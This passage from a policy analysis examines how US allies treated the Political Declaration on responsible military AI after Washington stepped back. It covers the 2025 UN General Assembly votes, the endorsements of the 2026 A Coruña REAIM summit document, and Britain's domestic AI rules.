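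Britain's opposition to new law did not depend on the Declaration. Britain had co-sponsored the draft articles months before it endorsed the revised text, and it still opposed new law after the American process had stopped. In December 2025 Baroness Chapman, a Foreign Office minister, responded to a question about new rules for AI in warfare. She called existing humanitarian law "robust and adaptable" and said that discussions should focus on norms of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2025). The Declaration therefore probably did little to delay a treaty. It may have taken up time that diplomats would otherwise have spent on one, but the main obstacles already existed.

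### How reliable the statements are

Official statements show what a government was willing to support publicly, which depended partly on the audience. Britain left the Declaration out of its reply to its own Parliament but praised it at the United Nations, where naming other countries' initiatives is ordinary courtesy. The governments that replied in 2025 were probably also the more interested ones. More than 20 allies that had endorsed the Declaration are missing from the annex.

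Wording that resembles the Declaration is poor evidence of its influence. In its 2023 defence AI strategy, which it summarised for the United Nations, Norway called for well-defined uses, testing throughout a system's life, trained operators and a way to take corrective action when a system behaves unexpectedly. But Norway had still not endorsed the Declaration in March 2024, and it could have taken all of this from NATO's 2021 principles.

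In August 2025, the Australian Government wrote that forums such as the Declaration "set future directions and share lessons learnt", although the endorsing states had apparently held no plenary for 17 months. Australia may have been hoping for a revival, or its officials may have been repeating an agreed position that nobody had updated.

American officials' reports of allied enthusiasm need even more caution, because those officials were describing the success of their own policy. In Vergun's November 2023 article, the Pentagon's news service introduced the endorsement total by saying that the United States was "leading global efforts" on norms. Hicks listed the almost 60 endorsements among achievements when she opened the Pentagon's forum in October 2024, and outsiders could check that figure against the published list of endorsing states. She also said that allies and partners were now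 using the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines and toolkits, but she did not name any of those allies or partners in the remarks that DefenseScoop quoted.

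## What allies did after the United States stepped back

Washington's meetings on the Declaration stopped in 2025, so allies could no longer show their support by attending them. They soon had two chances to back other texts on responsible military AI without the United States, in a UN vote late that year and at the REAIM summit in February 2026. Both texts addressed many of the same issues as the Declaration.

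### The change in Washington

On 24 December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. According to the United Nations roll call, the United States and Israel voted in favour, while Russia and North Korea voted against. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the resolution, which led to the secretary-general's 2025 report.

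The next autumn, the same two sponsors made a modest proposal for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, open to all states as well as companies, researchers and campaigners. This time the United States voted no, first on 6 November 2025 in the First Committee, which handles disarmament and security for the Assembly, as Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 167 votes to 5, again with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

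The United States' *Explanation of vote* said the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The administration argued that the resolution risked starting a global governance regime with centralised control over a critical technology and American "warfighters", which would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

Three days of talks cannot control any army, so the administration must have been objecting to what might follow. That worry had some basis, since the secretary-general had recommended a dedicated UN process. But the administration also voted against much else at the UN that autumn. On the same day, it cast the only vote against the UN Disarmament Commission's report, with 168 in favour. Its vote on military AI is therefore better evidence of hostility to the UN than of a change of mind about testing or training.

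In its explanation of vote, the United States still called itself the "gold standard" for military AI, citing its policy on autonomy in weapon systems and its ethical principles for AI, which it described as the first of their kind. It did not mention the Declaration there or in its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), delivered on 27 October, although it had called the Declaration's ten measures "foundational" earlier that year. In the explanation of vote, it also welcomed engagement with other countries "outside the UN". The Declaration had offered this kind of engagement, but there is no sign that Washington took the opportunity to revive it.

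The Pentagon, by then renamed the Department of War, published a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026. According to Just Security, the strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism" and sets no limit on the use of AI beyond "any lawful use". That is a lower public standard than the Declaration's, because an army could use a system lawfully, the subject of measure B, without keeping the auditable documentation in measure F, for example. The strategy does not prove that the Pentagon tests its systems any less, and only two months earlier American diplomats had proudly cited the department's older policies.

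### How the endorsing allies voted

At least 37 US allies had endorsed the Declaration by the time of the 2025 vote. They were the 32 allies on the US State Department's November 2023 list, Sweden, which had joined NATO by the time of the vote, and four later endorsers (Bahrain, Israel, New Zealand and Poland). The roll call in the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) shows that 36 of the 37 voted for the resolution on 6 November, while Israel voted with the United States.

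Most of the 36 also sponsored the resolution. It had 66 co-sponsors besides its two main sponsors, the Netherlands and South Korea, and Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin name 48 of them. Those 48 and the two main sponsors include 31 of the 37 allies, among them Britain, France, Germany, Canada, Australia and Poland. Japan and New Zealand voted in favour but are not named as co-sponsors.

Israel seems to have objected to less of the resolution than its final vote suggests. The committee voted separately on seven of the operative paragraphs, which contain a resolution's decisions and requests. The United States opposed six of them and was the only country to oppose two. Israel opposed one, supported one and abstained on five. None of the other 36 allies opposed or abstained on any of the seven. Israel had voted for the 2024 resolution, so it may have been following the United States more than objecting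 to the new text.

The allies' break with the United States was modest. They supported the second version of a resolution that the United States had supported a year earlier, and total support in the First Committee hardly changed, from 165 votes in the United Nations' 2024 count to 163 in 2025. The resolution also committed them to very little. According to a United Nations transcript, its sponsors acknowledged when they introduced it that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still working out their national approaches.

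On other AI resolutions that autumn, some allies voted more like the United States. Britain and France had already promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, but they joined the United States, Israel and Russia in opposing a Mexican resolution that demanded human control over nuclear command systems containing AI. It passed by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Poland and Türkiye abstained on a resolution on lethal autonomous weapon systems that the United States and Israel opposed. Allies voted for more talks on military AI over US opposition, but several did not support resolutions that concerned their own nuclear weapons or moved towards negotiations on autonomous weapons.

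### From Seoul to A Coruña

The third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, was a harder test of allied support. Neither the United States nor China endorsed its outcome document, "Pathways to Action". *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, counts 85 states at the meeting. *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, by Horowitz and Kahn, reports that only 35 of them had endorsed the document by the following week. More than 60 states, including the United States, had backed the "Blueprint for Action" at the Seoul summit in September 2024.

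The total later rose above 35. RSIS counted 40 endorsements by 26 February, and *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), an undated official list from Spain's Foreign Ministry, names 45 states. Support therefore fell by roughly a quarter from the Seoul total, not by the two-fifths or more that the first reports implied. The Spanish list includes Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and South Korea, though press accounts had disagreed about South Korea.

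The list includes 27 of the 37 allies that had endorsed the Declaration. The table compares the list with how the allies acted at the UN three months earlier.

| Allies that had endorsed the Declaration | Named sponsor of the 2025 UN resolution | First Committee vote | On Spain's A Coruña list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 allies, including Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and South Korea | Yes | For | Yes |
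| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Slovakia | Yes | For | No |
| Hungary, Japan | No | For | Yes |
| Bahrain, Montenegro, New Zealand | No | For | No |
| Israel | No | Against | No |

Norway and the Philippines, two treaty allies that Depp had wanted Washington to recruit for the Declaration in 2024, also endorsed the A Coruña document.

Horowitz and Kahn blame the low total on uncertainty about relations with the great powers, above all with Washington. They argue that governments unsure where they will stand with the United States find it hard to sign principles it might oppose. Horowitz had promoted the Declaration as a Pentagon official, so he had reason to think American leadership mattered. RSIS also points to transatlantic tensions, including European fears that the United States would annex Greenland, and to the loss of momentum when the summit was delayed from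 2025 to 2026. It rejects the idea that the UN talks drew support away from REAIM, because the Netherlands and South Korea were behind both.

Another explanation is that the new document was more demanding. The Seoul text contained little about how to put its principles into practice, and the organisers of the third summit set out to correct that. Governments that were willing to endorse principles may have hesitated to endorse a list of procedures.

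The voting record suggests that fear of offending Washington was not the whole explanation. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland and Slovakia sponsored a UN resolution that the United States publicly attacked, but later did not endorse the A Coruña summit document, which the United States had merely declined to join. Sponsoring the resolution carried the greater risk of offending Washington. Relations did worsen between November and February, but Denmark, the ally with the most at stake over Greenland, endorsed the summit document.

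Some of these allies may not have endorsed because the commitments were more demanding. Lithuania had warned the UN in 2025 against excessive restrictions on military AI, and Poland had abstained in a vote on autonomous weapons. Both border Russia and might not want extra procedures for systems they expect to need soon. But Finland and Norway also border Russia, and they endorsed. Some of the missing governments may only have been slow, since ten states joined after the first count. No public statement by any of the ten missing allies establishes why it did not endorse.

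### What the new document asks for

The A Coruña text is more detailed than the Declaration, but it is hardly onerous. REAIM (2026) invites states to conduct legal reviews, test systems for defined uses, train operators and commanders, and keep audit trails, which correspond to measures B, F, G, H and I. It then adds practical steps that the Declaration lacks:

- writing testing requirements into procurement and military doctrine, with certification of systems where appropriate;
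- a structured period of training and familiarisation before personnel use a system in operations;
- procedures for reporting incidents and learning from them;
- protection against data poisoning, in which an adversary corrupts the data a system relies on;
- a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer.

Much of the document's wording lets governments avoid firm commitments. They should "consider" risk assessments, "encourage" clear chains of command and share information where national security allows. The document is also weaker than the Declaration in one important respect, because it omits measure J's call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. It also does not address human control of nuclear weapons, although an independent commission set up through REAIM had recommended a binding agreement on the subject.

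An ally that endorsed both the Declaration and the A Coruña document has therefore continued to support most of the Declaration's content, but not necessarily the Declaration itself. The A Coruña document expressly builds on the two earlier REAIM texts and never mentions the Declaration.

### Geneva, Nairobi and the Declaration's unfinished work

The United States did not attend the Geneva exchanges of 15 to 17 June 2026, and Just Security calls it the most notable absentee. Russia attended despite having voted against the resolution, and called REAIM, to which it had not been invited, "destructive". China supported a new UN process and criticised American oversight of AI companies.

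Most governments at the meeting wanted a permanent UN forum, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which any member state can join. The Netherlands had told the First Committee in 2025 (*UNGA 1C80*) that it and South Korea would "continue to carry this effort forward". The two allies could propose a working group at the First Committee's session in October 2026, or wait for the conference on 16 to 20 November that was to settle the future of the separate talks on autonomous weapons. Many states wanted to know the result of that conference before committing to another process. Just Security thought a resolution creating a working group would win broad support, but doubted that the new forum would appear soon.

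Kenya, which the United States designated a major non-NATO ally in 2024, announced in Geneva that it would host the fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027. When RSIS raised the question of another summit in February, nobody had offered to host one. American officials may still take part, since the administration has rejected a UN role but not REAIM.

None of this directly replaces what the Declaration's working groups were meant to do. Horowitz and Kahn proposed that REAIM take over some of the Declaration's capacity-building work, which helps countries with little experience of military AI. Just Security had similarly suggested that the summits could fill the gap on practical questions. The overlap in membership supports the idea, since the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain have all endorsed the Declaration and hosted REAIM summits. The summits also have closed sessions, so governments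 need not discuss failed tests in front of companies and campaigners.

There is no public sign that anyone has carried out the transfer Horowitz and Kahn proposed. The A Coruña document, which governments agreed on before that proposal, promotes regional centres of excellence, exchanges of good practice and directories of contacts, but it gives no organisation the job and sets aside no money. RSIS notes that it also left out the commission's recommendations for a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts, either of which could have taken over from the working groups. The closest replacement is a centre on AI, peace and security that the UN's disarmament research institute opened in Geneva on 17 June 2026. Its work includes capacity-building, but it is part of the UN, not REAIM.

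### Practice at home: the British case

Votes and summit documents require little of a government. Steene and Jenks read measure A as a commitment to do work inside each country's defence organisations, beyond endorsing the Declaration politically, so a better test of uptake is whether allies changed their own rules.

At first glance, Britain appears to have acted on the Declaration. In 2024, a year after Britain endorsed it, the defence ministry issued JSP 936, its instructions on dependable AI. In 2025 the ministry published a report on its responsible-AI officers. These officers fit the Declaration's measure C, on supervision by senior officials, and the A Coruña document later recommended officials of this kind.

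But JSP 936 applies Britain's own ethical principles of 2022, which predate the first version of the Declaration. Britain was therefore already committed to most of this work and would probably have written similar rules without the Declaration. A reference to the Declaration in either British document would not change that, because officials routinely cite international texts that agree with what they already plan to do. Stronger evidence would be a British rule that departed from the 2022 principles to follow the Declaration, or one that officials traced to the working groups, but no such rule is known.
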